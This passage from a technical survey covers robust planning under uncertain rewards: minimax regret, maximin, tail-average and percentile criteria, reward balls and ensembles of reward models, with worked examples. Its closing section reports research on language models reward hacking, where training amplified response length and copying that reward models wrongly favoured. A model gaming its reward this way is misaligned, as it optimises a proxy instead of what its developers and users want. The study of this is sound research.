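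A subset of the policies is often enough. If the best policy in the subset is within ε of optimal for every possible reward function, then the computed policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the minimum. With 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in the minimax regret below 2%. In a follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier choose the subset so that they can compute ε at every stage. They also replace policies that the user's answers have ruled out as optimal with more useful ones.

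### Deterministic policies and uncertain transitions

The linear program for a finite list requires that the agent can randomise and knows the transition probabilities. If it can't randomise, the earlier problem of splitting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 kg evenly between two materials is just as hard under regret. The best total is 26 under either candidate, so minimising the worst regret is the same as maximising the worst total.

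In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study finite lists of models that may differ in both rewards and transitions. They prove that finding the best deterministic stationary policy is NP-hard. Their proof encodes a logic formula in the models so that the formula is satisfiable exactly when some policy has zero regret under every model. If only the rewards differed, the linear program could determine whether such a policy exists, because a randomised policy with zero regret can only mix deterministic policies that also have zero regret. So unless P = NP, the hardness in their proof must come from the differences in transitions.

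With uncertain transitions, the largest gap in value between two policies may lie between the corners of the uncertainty set, even if each policy's own worst case is at a corner. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies whose values differ by x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. The difference is zero at both corners, x = 0 and x = 1, and largest near x = 0.54. The paper also shows that checking the regret of a given policy is coNP-hard when the transitions of each state and action vary independently, even though such rectangular sets make a policy's worst-case value easy to compute.

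Both papers also let the designer prepare several policies and choose among them later. Lutz and colleagues assume that the true model becomes known shortly before the agent starts, but that people have to approve or practise each policy in advance. In their tests, adding a second policy consistently reduced regret the most, often to almost zero. In the hall, the plans "L twice" and "R twice" together give zero regret if the owner says before the agent leaves which material is needed. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead recommends as many actions as possible in each state, while limiting the regret of every policy that follows the recommendations.

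### Lava, gold and the choice of criterion

A maximin policy guarantees a minimum reward, while a minimax-regret policy guarantees that no other policy would have done better by more than some amount D. The argument for regret, which Engelen and colleagues make, is that the worst-case value doesn't distinguish a bad policy from a situation that is bad for every policy. If all rewards are low under one candidate, a maximin agent may optimize only for that candidate, for tiny gains.

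This matters in training language models, where developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) let an opponent change the rewards of the possible answers to a prompt by a total of at most δ. If two answers have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and δ = 2, the policy that minimizes the worst regret under their formula gives the better-rated answer 75% of the time. A maximin policy would ignore the ratings and give each answer half the time.

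They then trained language models with an approximation of the regret method and scored them on a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. The regret method's peak score was 1.43. Two standard methods, which use the reward estimates as they are and don't plan for a worst case, peaked at 1.27 and 1.20. The method based on worst-case reward did worse than both, with a peak of 0.79.

Minimising regret can also make an agent reckless. In the first lava example, the short route was worth −23 if lava is bad and +17 if it is good, while the detour was worth −7 either way. The short route therefore has a regret of 16 if lava is bad, and the detour has a regret of 24 if lava is good. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret drives through the lava if it can't randomise, and does so 60% of the time if it can. Because missing a pot of gold counts as much as an equally large loss, the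 agent is no longer too cautious about gold, but it also loses its protection from lava.

Regret also depends on options that the agent doesn't take. The two earlier actions, with features (5, 2) and (1, 3), have worst regrets of 1 and 4, so the agent takes the first. If a third action with features (0, 7) becomes available, the worst regrets become 5, 4 and 5, and the agent switches to the second. The maximin choice is the first action in both cases.

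Minimising the average regret over a posterior, instead of the maximum regret, ignores the spread of the weights. It is the same as maximising the expected reward, because the average of V*(w) is the same for every policy. Xu adds a penalty for the variance of the regret, which gives a convex quadratic program that standard software can solve.

The designer can also minimise the worst regret subject to a floor on the worst-case reward, which adds only one linear constraint per candidate. With a floor of −12 in the lava example, the agent may take the short route at most 31% of the time. If Rob must never enter lava, the designer has to apply the floor to every trajectory, and any floor above −23 then leaves only the detour.

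## Candidate weights sampled from a posterior

So far the candidate weights have formed a short list or a region with known limits. An agent that infers its weights from evidence, as Rob does, instead has a probability distribution that may cover infinitely many weight vectors. The usual shortcut is to draw a finite sample from this posterior and treat the sampled vectors as the candidates. The agent's behaviour then depends partly on how many vectors it draws and which ones.

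### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned with sampled weights in Lavaland, where only the test maps contain lava. In the two versions with known terrain features, they drew the proxy weights at random. In the harder versions, where the robot has only noisy observations, the proxy reward was 1 for a target cell, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The proxy was either a linear reward fitted to the raw observations or a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and returned that label's value.

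The experiment compared a robot that took the proxy reward literally with cautious robots that used two approximations of the posterior, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava cell. Caution reduced lava entries when the robot had terrain features, and it worked about as well when the proxy was linear in the raw observations. The paper reports these results in bar charts without exact percentages.

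All the methods did worse with the classifier. A single mislabelled lava cell can lead the literal robot astray. If the classifier mistook one lava cell in ten for a target, a map with ten lava cells would contain at least one false target 65% of the time. The cautious robots struggled because their candidate rewards were linear in the raw observations, while the proxy's behaviour came from labels that were not a linear function of those observations. They had to find weights that roughly reproduced this behaviour and also work out which of those weights were uncertain.

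The measure doesn't count whether the robot reaches its target, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The experiments therefore show that caution keeps the robot out of lava, but not how much reward the robot loses by being cautious.

### Why the per-state minimum did better

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods on the two versions with terrain features. The better result for the per-state minimum, mentioned earlier, comes from this comparison. No other choice they compared made as large a difference.

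They explain this by how the samples cover the terrains. A per-state minimum can take a bad weight for lava from one sample and a bad weight for grass from another, whereas for a whole-trajectory minimum, a single sample has to contain the worst weight for every terrain.

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar terrains, and each is harmful in 10% of the posterior, independently of the others. A sample penalises all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. The chance that at least one of 50 samples does so is

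1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

The chance that the 50 samples include at least one penalty for each terrain, not necessarily in the same sample, is

(1 − 0.9⁵⁰)³ ≈ 98.5%.

A whole-trajectory planner would need about 4,200 samples to have the same chance of drawing all three penalties together.

But a planner doesn't always need the joint sample. A route that crosses only one unfamiliar terrain needs only a sample that penalises that terrain. Even on a route that crosses all three, one penalty may be enough to make a detour look better. Suppose the route crosses one cell of each terrain, and each harmful cell costs 10 while the others cost nothing. How many penalties a single sample must contain depends on the detour:

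| Value of the detour | Penalties needed in one sample | Chance that 50 samples include such a sample |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| −15 | 2 | 76% |
| −25 | 3 | 5% |

Lava was the only new terrain in the version without sensors, so the joint sample there would have to combine lava with something familiar. Training narrows the weight on dirt but need not determine it exactly. Take the earlier choice between a short route with three dirt cells and two lava cells and a detour with seven dirt cells, and suppose the planner has drawn two samples:

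| Dirt weight | Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −23 | −7 |
| −4 | 0 | −12 | −28 |

The whole-trajectory minimum is −23 for the short route and −28 for the detour, so the robot drives through lava even though one of its samples penalises lava heavily. The per-state minimum uses −4 for dirt and −10 for lava, which lowers the short route to −32, so the robot takes the detour. If a third sample contained both −4 and −10, the whole-trajectory planner would also take the detour.

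Whether the per-state minimum is a good shortcut depends on the posterior. If the weights are independent, every combination of them is possible, and the per-state minimum finds the bad combinations with far fewer samples than a whole-trajectory planner would need. If the evidence links the weights, as in the hall or in the version with two sensors, the per-state minimum may combine weights that can't be true together, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this.

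A planner can avoid both problems by using known independence between weights. If the lava weight is independent of the rest, the planner can pair each of 50 sampled lava weights with each of the 50 sampled vectors for the other features. This gives 2,500 candidates without further inference and preserves the dependencies among the other weights.

The appendix's comparison is weak evidence for per-state minima in general. It probably used the same measure as the main experiment, in which case it would have scored planners on avoiding lava and ignored what they gave up to do so. Such a measure favors the more conservative planner.

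### More samples, more caution

Adding a sample can lower a policy's minimum but never raise it. Suppose the posterior for the lava weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The lowest of 10 samples is then about −15 on average, the lowest of 100 about −25 and the lowest of 1,000 about −32. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so with enough samples the robot would accept almost any detour to avoid lava. The number of samples therefore affects how cautious the robot is, even if the programmer chose it to suit the available computing time.

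Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, work out exactly what the minimum of a sample measures. Sort a policy's possible values from worst to best and let η be the position in that order, from 0 to 1. For N fresh samples, the expected minimum is a weighted average of the policy's values, in which position η has weight

N·(1 − η)^(N−1).

With one sample, all positions count equally and the result is the mean. As N grows, the worst outcomes count for more. The average position is 1/(N + 1), or about the 9th percentile for 10 samples and the 1st for 100.

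If the true weights come from the same posterior, a policy chosen without using the samples earns less than the lowest of its N sampled values with probability at most 1/(N + 1), or about 2% for 50 samples. But a planner uses the samples to choose a policy that does well on them, so the probability that the policy does worse than the lowest value the planner computed is usually higher than 2%.

Liampas tried two kinds of caution, each at two settings. One took the lowest reward for each state across 10 or 100 samples. The other took the average of each state's sampled rewards and subtracted 1 or 100 times their variance. The variance penalty with a multiplier of 1 worked best when judged by both lost reward and variance. The test favoured it somewhat, because low variance was one of the two measures.

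Drawing more samples doesn't make a variance penalty systematically more cautious, but the penalty can make the agent reject an action that is never worse than the one it chooses. Suppose one action is certainly worth 1 and another is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5. The second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its score (mean minus variance) is −1, and the agent chooses the first. Penalising variance state by state also ignores that the lava weight is the same in every cell. Crossing two lava cells has four times the variance of crossing one, but a per-state penalty only doubles.

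### The tail average

The tail average, which financial economists call conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean over the worst fraction τ of cases. With ten equally likely samples, it is a policy's lowest value at τ = 10%, the average of its two lowest values at τ = 20%, and the ordinary mean at τ = 100%.

Suppose policy X scores 10 under nine of the ten samples and −20 under the tenth, while policy Y scores 2 under all of them. X has the better mean, 7 against 2, and Y the better minimum. For τ of at least 10%, the tail average of X is

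( 0.1·(−20) + (τ − 0.1)·10 ) / τ = 10 − 3/τ,

which gives these values:

| Tail fraction τ | Tail average of X | Tail average of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | 2 | Y |
| 20% | −5 | 2 | Y |
| 37.5% | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | X |
| 100% | 7 | 2 | X |

Drawing more samples affects the minimum and the tail average differently. Suppose the bad outcome for X has a probability of 1%. Ten samples include it 10% of the time, 100 samples 63% of the time and 500 samples more than 99% of the time. A planner that maximises the minimum would therefore usually choose X with ten samples and Y with 500. The tail average of X at τ = 20% approaches 8.5 as the sample grows, so a planner that uses it settles on X. With a small sample, this planner can still choose wrongly, because one bad outcome in ten samples makes the estimated tail average −5.

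Chen and Bowling connect the two measures by averaging the worst k of N samples. If N grows while k/N stays the same, this approaches the tail average for τ = k/N. They tested this on a simplified diabetes problem in which a patient chooses an insulin dose at each of three meals, with both the rewards and the transition probabilities uncertain. A policy planned for the worst 10 of 50 samples did slightly better in the worst fifth of cases than one planned for the worst 1 of 5. It did worse in the better cases because its objective puts less weight on them.

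The algorithm draws N new models in every round, finds the k models on which the current policy does worst, picks one of these at random and adjusts the policy to do better on it. Because it keeps drawing new models, it doesn't fit the policy to one fixed sample.

### A linear program for the tail average

For a fixed sample, a planner can maximise the tail average with a small change to the maximin program. The change uses a formula that works for any distribution:

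tail average of V = max over σ of [ σ − (1/τ) · E max(σ − V, 0) ].

Here V is the policy's value under random weights and σ is a cut-off. Raising σ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and P(V < σ)/τ to the penalty, so the expression increases until the probability that V is below σ reaches τ. For X at τ = 37.5%, the best cut-off is 10. The penalty is then 0.1·30/0.375 = 8, which leaves 10 − 8 = 2, as in the table.

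Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this formula with occupancy measures. If candidate k has probability pk, the program is

maximise σ − (1/τ) · Σ pk·zk subject to

- zk ≥ σ − Σ x(s, a)·wk·φ(s), for each candidate k,
- zk ≥ 0, for each candidate k,
- the flow constraint for each state,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action.

The variable zk is the amount by which the value under candidate k falls short of σ. The maximin program allows no shortfall, while this one allows it at a price of pk/τ per unit. If τ is no larger than the smallest pk, a unit of shortfall costs at least as much as the planner gains by raising σ, so the two programs have the same optimal value. (The version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the penalty. This must be a misprint, because the objective would then have no upper limit.)

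The tail average is also a per-policy worst case over mixtures, but the opponent can't raise any candidate's probability above pk/τ. For X at τ = 37.5%, the opponent can raise the probability of the bad sample from 10% to 26.7%, which makes X worth 0.733·10 − 0.267·20 = 2. Again, a stationary policy is enough if the agent can't observe its rewards, but it may have to randomise.

Brown and colleagues don't rely on the tail average alone. They maximise

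λ · mean + (1 − λ) · tail average,

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent ignores the spread of the weights, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. They point out that a planner that looks only at unlikely bad cases may behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

### What the tail average changed in practice

In their first experiment, Brown and colleagues considered a factory that decides whether to replace a machine's parts at each of four stages of ageing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but very high costs become more likely as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set τ to 1%, so the tail held 20 of them. With λ = 1, the factory never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes did so at the second and third. Intermediate values of λ improved the tail average considerably and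 made the mean only slightly worse.

The second experiment used a demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator reached the exit over white cells, but didn't show what to do in the top right corner, where a shortcut crosses red. Brown and colleagues again drew 2,000 samples, with τ = 5%. At λ = 0, the agent took a shortcut through one red cell, because some samples penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, which made a long white detour risky too. Subtracting the demonstrator's reward under each sample, with the posterior unchanged, was enough to make the agent avoid red completely, because heavy penalties on white cells then lowered the demonstrator's reward as well.

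Both versions did better than the linear program for apprenticeship learning (LPAL) and than a method that ignores risk. The comparison with LPAL is less informative than it looks because Brown and colleagues didn't assume that they knew the signs of the weights, so they changed LPAL to allow either sign. As the apprenticeship results show, LPAL can then do little more than match the demonstrator. They also scored every policy on the posterior that their own method had used for planning.

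The program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle on problems of this size. Obtaining the samples can take longer, because the Bayesian sampling method solves a planning problem for each weight vector it considers.

### Percentile criteria

A designer might prefer a guarantee of the form "at least y with 90% probability". *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies criteria of this kind, where the planner chooses the policy with the highest y. At 90%, y is 10 for X and 2 for Y, so the planner chooses X. It would still choose X if X's bad outcome were −20,000 instead of −20, because the criterion does not depend on how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are.

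Percentile criteria are easy to optimise when the weights have a normal distribution with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy with feature counts μ then has a normally distributed value, and the level it reaches with 95% probability is

w̄·μ − 1.64 · √(μᵀΣμ).

This expression has the same form as the earlier worst case over all weights within a fixed distance of an estimate, and standard software can maximise it. The tail average for τ = 5% is identical except that 2.06 replaces 1.64. For normal distributions, choosing between a percentile and a tail average therefore only changes how heavily the spread is penalised.

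*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Delage and Mannor showed percentile optimisation is NP-hard for general reward distributions. With a finite sample, the difficulty is deciding which candidates to ignore. A planner that may ignore 5 of 50 samples can choose from 2,118,760 sets of five, and each set leads to a different linear program.

Chen and Bowling give a condition that separates the known easy criteria from the known hard ones. A planner can approximate the best policy efficiently if the criterion never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one and its weights don't vary too much. The mean, the minimum and the tail average all give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones, but the 10th percentile doesn't, because it gives no weight to outcomes below it. Chen and Bowling conjecture that some form of this condition is also necessary.

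The tail average is never higher than the corresponding percentile, so the linear program also provides a percentile guarantee, though perhaps not the best one. This avoids optimizing the percentile directly, which is hard. For example, if a policy's tail average is 2 at τ = 10%, its value is at least 2 with at least 90% probability.

Another workaround is to build a region that contains, say, 80% of the posterior and plan for the worst case inside it. This can be far too cautious. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a one-step example with three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Their probabilities are uncertain, with means of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The worst-case value in the region is 0.025, but the value the policy exceeds with 80% probability works out at about 0.15. The region extends equally far in every direction, so it goes much further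 towards the bad outcome than an 80% guarantee requires.

Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, defend percentiles because a few extreme samples can move a tail average a long way but hardly affect a percentile. In their test, a decision maker saw 1,000 sampled rewards for each of two actions, one slightly better than the other, and chose by either the 10th percentile or the 10% tail average. When extreme rewards were most common, the percentile identified the better action markedly more often. This argument is strong if the extremes are mostly noise, but weaker for lava, where the rare disaster is the reason for planning cautiously.

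Ruan and colleagues also allow for the posterior being wrong. They let an opponent move the reward distribution by up to a distance θ and maximise a weighted average of the worst-case mean and the worst-case percentile. Under their assumptions, the worst-case percentile equals a stricter percentile of the original distribution. The worst-case mean equals the original mean minus θ times the length of the vector x of occupancy measures. In their experiments, this method beat four others, including that of Brown and colleagues, on the mean and on the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles. These measures are close to the quantities it optimises, whereas Brown and colleagues target the tail average.

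### Asking the designer

All these criteria take the posterior as given, but the agent can also narrow it if the designer can answer questions. In the hall, an agent that doesn't know which material its owner needs can guarantee 1, and an agent that does know gets 2. The agent that doesn't know should therefore ask whenever getting an answer means giving up less than a kilogram of the right material. In an earlier paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, Delage and Mannor likewise propose a strategy for spending money, time or computation on reducing uncertainty.

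Liampas's agent asks which of several reward functions works best. This type of question comes from Active Inverse Reward Design, which uses it in a single training environment. Liampas's agent instead collects the environments it meets into batches and asks the same question about each environment in a batch. To choose a question, it looks for the set of five reward functions whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. After each answer, it updates the posterior and uses it as the starting point for the next environment.

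In his runs, the single-environment method came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it exactly, after these numbers of answers:

| Environments per batch | Maximum questions per batch | Questions needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Varying the environments probably matters more than varying the questions. Two weights that always act together on one map may act separately on another, just as Rob's two sensors gave the same readings in training and different ones in the test. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the agent needed about 40 answers. While the agent was still very uncertain, the variance of its reward was roughly half as large with cautious planning as with a planner that maximised the expected reward.

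Liampas's agent chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights, whether or not that uncertainty affects what the agent does. A rule like Regan and Boutilier's, which favours questions that matter to the current policy, might reduce the number of answers the agent needs.

Unlike Liampas's simulated designer, a person would have to judge the behaviour that each proposed reward function produces separately for each environment in the batch. Liampas also tried asking for a single answer for the whole batch, but the posterior then did not converge on one reward function.

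## Problems too large for a linear program

The linear programs so far have a variable for every pair of state and action, and their flow constraints contain the transition probabilities. This is manageable for a grid with 3,600 cells. But the state of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use for testing, consists of 27 numbers. Rounding each number to one of ten levels would still leave 10²⁷ states. The transition probabilities would also be missing, because the simulator only shows what happens when the robot takes an action. Language models also have too many states, since 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) allow about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

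In problems this large, an agent improves its policy step by step from experience, and the policy is usually a neural network. The designer can still check the worst case of the finished policy. A trajectory's feature counts give its reward under every candidate set of weights, so one batch of test runs is enough to evaluate them all. With 50 candidates and 10,000 fresh trajectories, the designer can be 95% confident that no true value is below its estimate by more than 2% of the range of returns. It is harder to keep the guarantee that no other policy has a better worst case.

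### A ball of reward functions

Gadot and colleagues start from an estimate r₀ of the whole reward function and assume that the true one lies within a distance α of it:

( Σ |r(s, a) − r₀(s, a)|^p )^(1/p) ≤ α, summing over states and actions.

The limit applies to all the errors together, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Unless p is infinite, the set isn't rectangular.

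A policy with occupancy measure x earns Σ x·r₀ plus Σ x·(r − r₀), and the opponent controls only the second sum. By Hölder's inequality, that sum can't fall below −α·‖x‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For finite p above 1, the opponent reaches this limit with

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) − α · ( x(s, a) / ‖x‖_q )^(q−1),

so the worst-case value of the policy is

Σ x(s, a)·r₀(s, a) − α·‖x‖_q.

At p = 2, this is the earlier formula for weights within a fixed distance of an estimate, with a separate weight for every state and action. The opponent lowers the rewards that the agent collects most often by the largest amounts, so the agent does better to spread its visits. With a set that is rectangular by state, the agent also benefits from spreading, but only over the actions within each state. If p is infinite, the opponent can lower every reward by α, so every policy loses α/(1 − γ) and the best policy is the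 same as without an opponent.

In the hall, suppose the estimated rewards are the averages of the two candidates, 0.5 for L and R and 0.4 for S, with α = 0.3 and p = 2. The best plan makes 0.8 expected visits to L, 0.8 to R and 0.4 to S. Its estimated value is 0.96 and the length of x is 1.2, so it guarantees 0.96 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.6. The opponent's rewards are then 0.3 in every room, so every plan for two visits earns 0.6 against them and none can guarantee more.

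The plan from the exact linear program never enters S. With the ball, the agent enters S because the ball lets the reward of S vary, although S is worth 0.4 under both candidates. The ball needs a radius of 0.71 to contain both candidates, and the guarantee drops to 0.12, compared with 1 from the linear program. The plan still earns 0.94 under either candidate. Replacing a short list of candidates with a ball can therefore make the computed guarantee nearly useless while doing little harm to the policy.

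### Following the gradient

For a fixed policy, the formula gives the worst reward function, and the ordinary Bellman equation then gives the policy's value. The planner can't use the Bellman equation this way to find the best policy, because changing the policy changes x, which changes the worst reward function.

Gadot and colleagues use gradient ascent instead. At each step they compute the worst reward for the current policy, take the gradient of the policy's value while holding that reward fixed, and adjust the action probabilities. Holding the reward fixed is valid for a small step because the worst reward already minimizes the value, so a slight change in it has no first-order effect on the value.

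They prove that the gap to the best worst-case value after k steps is at most a constant times the initial gap, divided by k. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many steps, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. For uncertain transitions, they cite a bound that grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error. However, the constant in their own bound is less favourable than the one for a known reward. At p = 2, having ten times as many states multiplies their bound by about 316, compared with 10 for a known reward. The proof requires p to be finite and greater than 1, and every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state.

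They compared the ball with a rectangular set on random problems with 5 to 15 states and five actions. After training a policy for each set, they drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution around the estimate, with correlated errors, and averaged the worst 5% of the results. The ball gave the better average, and its results depended less on the choice of α.

However, the test favours the ball in two ways. First, the rectangular set allowed an error of α in each state separately, so with 15 states its total error could be 3.9 times as large as the ball's for the same α. Second, for normally distributed rewards, this tail average is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the policy's value. If the errors were independent and equally large, that standard deviation would be proportional to ‖x‖₂, which is the ball's penalty at p = 2.

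For larger problems, the method trains a policy, a value function and an estimate of the occupancy measure at the same time. It was tested on Ant and on Mountain Car, where a car has to drive out of a valley. Both tasks included an added penalty that applied within a range of positions or actions, and this range was changed after training. When the change was large, the resulting policy earned more reward than one trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and more than one trained on many different ranges.

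The policy trained with the penalty beat PPO even when the range stayed the same. Robustness can't explain this, because a robust policy can at most match the best policy for the unchanged reward. The penalty probably improved training, perhaps by making the agent explore more.

There is also a problem with the printed rule for estimating the occupancy measure. It updates each state's estimate from the state after it, but an agent's visits to a state come from the states before it. Suppose the agent starts in one state, moves to a second and stays there. At γ = 0.9, its discounted visits are 1 and 9, but the printed rule gives 1 and 0. If the code follows that rule, the agents in these two tests trained with a different penalty from the one in the theory.

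### A game between a policy and a reward

The ball and the finite list are special cases of a wider problem. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that minimises a function f of its occupancy measure, where f can be any convex function. For worst-case planning, f is minus the worst-case value. Matching an expert and exploring as evenly as possible also fit this form.

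Their method rests on the fact that a (continuous) convex function is a maximum of linear ones:

f(x) = max over λ of [ Σ λ(s, a)·x(s, a) − f*(λ) ],

where f*(λ) is the offset at which the linear function just touches f from below. With a finite list of candidates, −λ is a mixture of the candidate rewards and the offset is zero. The problem becomes a game in which a cost player chooses λ and a policy player faces an ordinary learning problem with reward −λ. After many rounds, the average of the policies is nearly optimal. Its error is at most the sum of two amounts, one per player, which measure how much worse the player did per round than with its best fixed choice in hindsight. With standard algorithms, both shrink as 1/√T over T rounds.

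Any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore be part of a worst-case planner. The multiplicative-weights algorithm and Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm are both instances of this game.

The policy player doesn't have to solve its problem in every round. In Zahavy and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows with 1/ε² if the policy player makes a single update per round, and with 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴, depending on the cost player, if it nearly solves its problem each time. These bounds assume that the cost player has the exact current occupancy measure, which in practice it has to estimate. With a finite list of candidate weights, it only needs the policy's return under each one.

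The guarantee is for the average policy, which is awkward for neural networks. In the hall, the multiplicative-weights algorithm alternated between two policies, L twice and R twice. Their average is optimal, but either one alone has a worst case of 0, so keeping only the last policy loses the guarantee. To get the guarantee, an agent has to store all the networks and draw one at random at the start of each run. Averaging the networks' parameters would give a different policy, and the earlier formula for merging policies requires their occupancy measures. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) uses the same averaging argument, and its solution is also a distribution over policies.

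Neural networks also undermine the assumption that the policy player does almost as well as its best fixed choice. Milosevic and Scherf note that the occupancy measure is a highly non-convex function of a network's parameters, so training may stop at a local optimum. In their view, a non-linear objective doesn't make this worse, because policy-gradient methods only use a linear approximation around the current policy. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the Bellman optimality equation, needs changes because that equation doesn't describe the optimal policy here.

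### Learning one policy instead of an average

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have looked for a single policy with a high worst case, usually for fairness. For example, a controller at a road junction can try to keep the longest waiting time among the four approaches short.

Park and colleagues search for the mixture of objectives under which the best achievable value is lowest. As their three-action problem showed, a best policy for that mixture may be far from maximin. They therefore add a bonus for randomness, which leaves only one best policy for each mixture. In that problem, with a bonus coefficient of 0.1, the agent takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time, close to the optimal 50%.

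They don't need the transition probabilities. To find out how to change the mixture, they perturb its weights about 20 times, briefly train a copy of the value network for each perturbed mixture, and fit a linear function to the resulting values.

At a simulated junction with more traffic from the north and south, the method's lowest return among the four directions was −1,455, compared with −2,397 for a controller that maximised the average and −1,837 for one that aimed at the per-trajectory minimum. This measure suits the method, because the method maximises it.

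Their second test was a maze with one item of one type and three of another. The new method collected on average 0.96 of the first type and 2.88 of the second, the average-reward method 0.76 and 2.56, and the per-trajectory method 0.64 and 0.60. A single policy can collect every item and is optimal for all three objectives, so the differences must come from how well each method learned. Park and colleagues explain that the per-trajectory method struggled because its value estimates start at zero, and the minimum stays at zero until the agent happens to find both types of item.

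Training all those copies takes a lot of memory and time. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, replace them with a direct update of the weight qk on each objective:

new qk ∝ qk^β · exp( −c·Vk ).

Here Vk is the current return on objective k, c is a positive number and β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 this would be a multiplicative-weights update. A lower β makes the weights more equal, which reduces the alternation between extreme policies. Byeon and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself then converges at a geometric rate if the agent has a table of states and evaluates each policy exactly.

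However, the worst case has little influence under the conditions the proof requires. With two objectives, three actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a randomness bonus of 0.1, the coefficient that pulls the weights together must be at least about 3 million. The weights then settle in proportion to exp(−Vk / 3,000,000). Since the returns can differ by at most 20, the weights are practically equal whatever the agent does. The theorem therefore establishes convergence to a policy that maximises the average of the objectives (plus the bonus). The theorem doesn't apply if a designer chooses a much weaker pull. Their neural-network version nevertheless outperformed earlier methods in several environments, including traffic control.

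Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, use a similar game to decide which tasks an agent should practise. For each task they compute

( reference return − current return ) / ( reference return − return of a random policy ),

and the agent practises tasks with large gaps more often. If the reference is the best achievable return, this is nearly the normalised regret from earlier, with a random policy in place of the worst one. The agent is told which task it faces, so it doesn't have to compromise between tasks as an agent with uncertain weights does. The worst case only directs its practice. On benchmarks with 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, this raised performance on the worst task and required less practice than other ways of choosing tasks.

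Since the best achievable return is rarely known, they use the highest return observed so far. If the agent is stuck at a low return, the gap then appears to be zero. Where a task has a clear criterion of success, they avoid this by using the theoretical maximum until the agent succeeds often enough, for example more than half the time, and then switching to the highest observed return. They also prove that the largest gap approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T, but only for a learner that does about as well over time as its best fixed policy, which training a neural network doesn't ensure.

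### The lowest of several reward models

For a language model, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and a complete response is a trajectory. A reward model learned from people's comparisons scores each response once at the end. Training usually also penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose a developer trains several reward models and gives each response the lowest of their scores. The minimum is then inside the expectation over responses, so it is a per-trajectory minimum. It is also a per-state minimum, because only the final state has an uncertain reward. That state already contains the whole response, so the developer doesn't have to add running totals to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works unchanged, and the main extra computation is running several reward models.

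*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed training language models on the lowest score from several reward models, or on their average score minus a multiple of the variance among the scores. Suppose five reward models score a bad response 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all of them score a good response 3. The averages are 3.4 and 3, so a language model trained on the average learns to give the bad response. The lowest scores are 2 and 3, so one trained on the lowest score learns to give the good response.

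The lowest score is guaranteed not to exceed the true reward if, for every response, at least one reward model doesn't overestimate that reward. It can be a different model each time. But if all five models score the bad response 9, the minimum is 9 and the variance is 0, so neither method detects the error.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In the comparison data, the preferred responses were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the source text. Training amplified both tendencies far beyond their levels in the data because all the reward models had learned to associate them with high reward. In another case, the outputs quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

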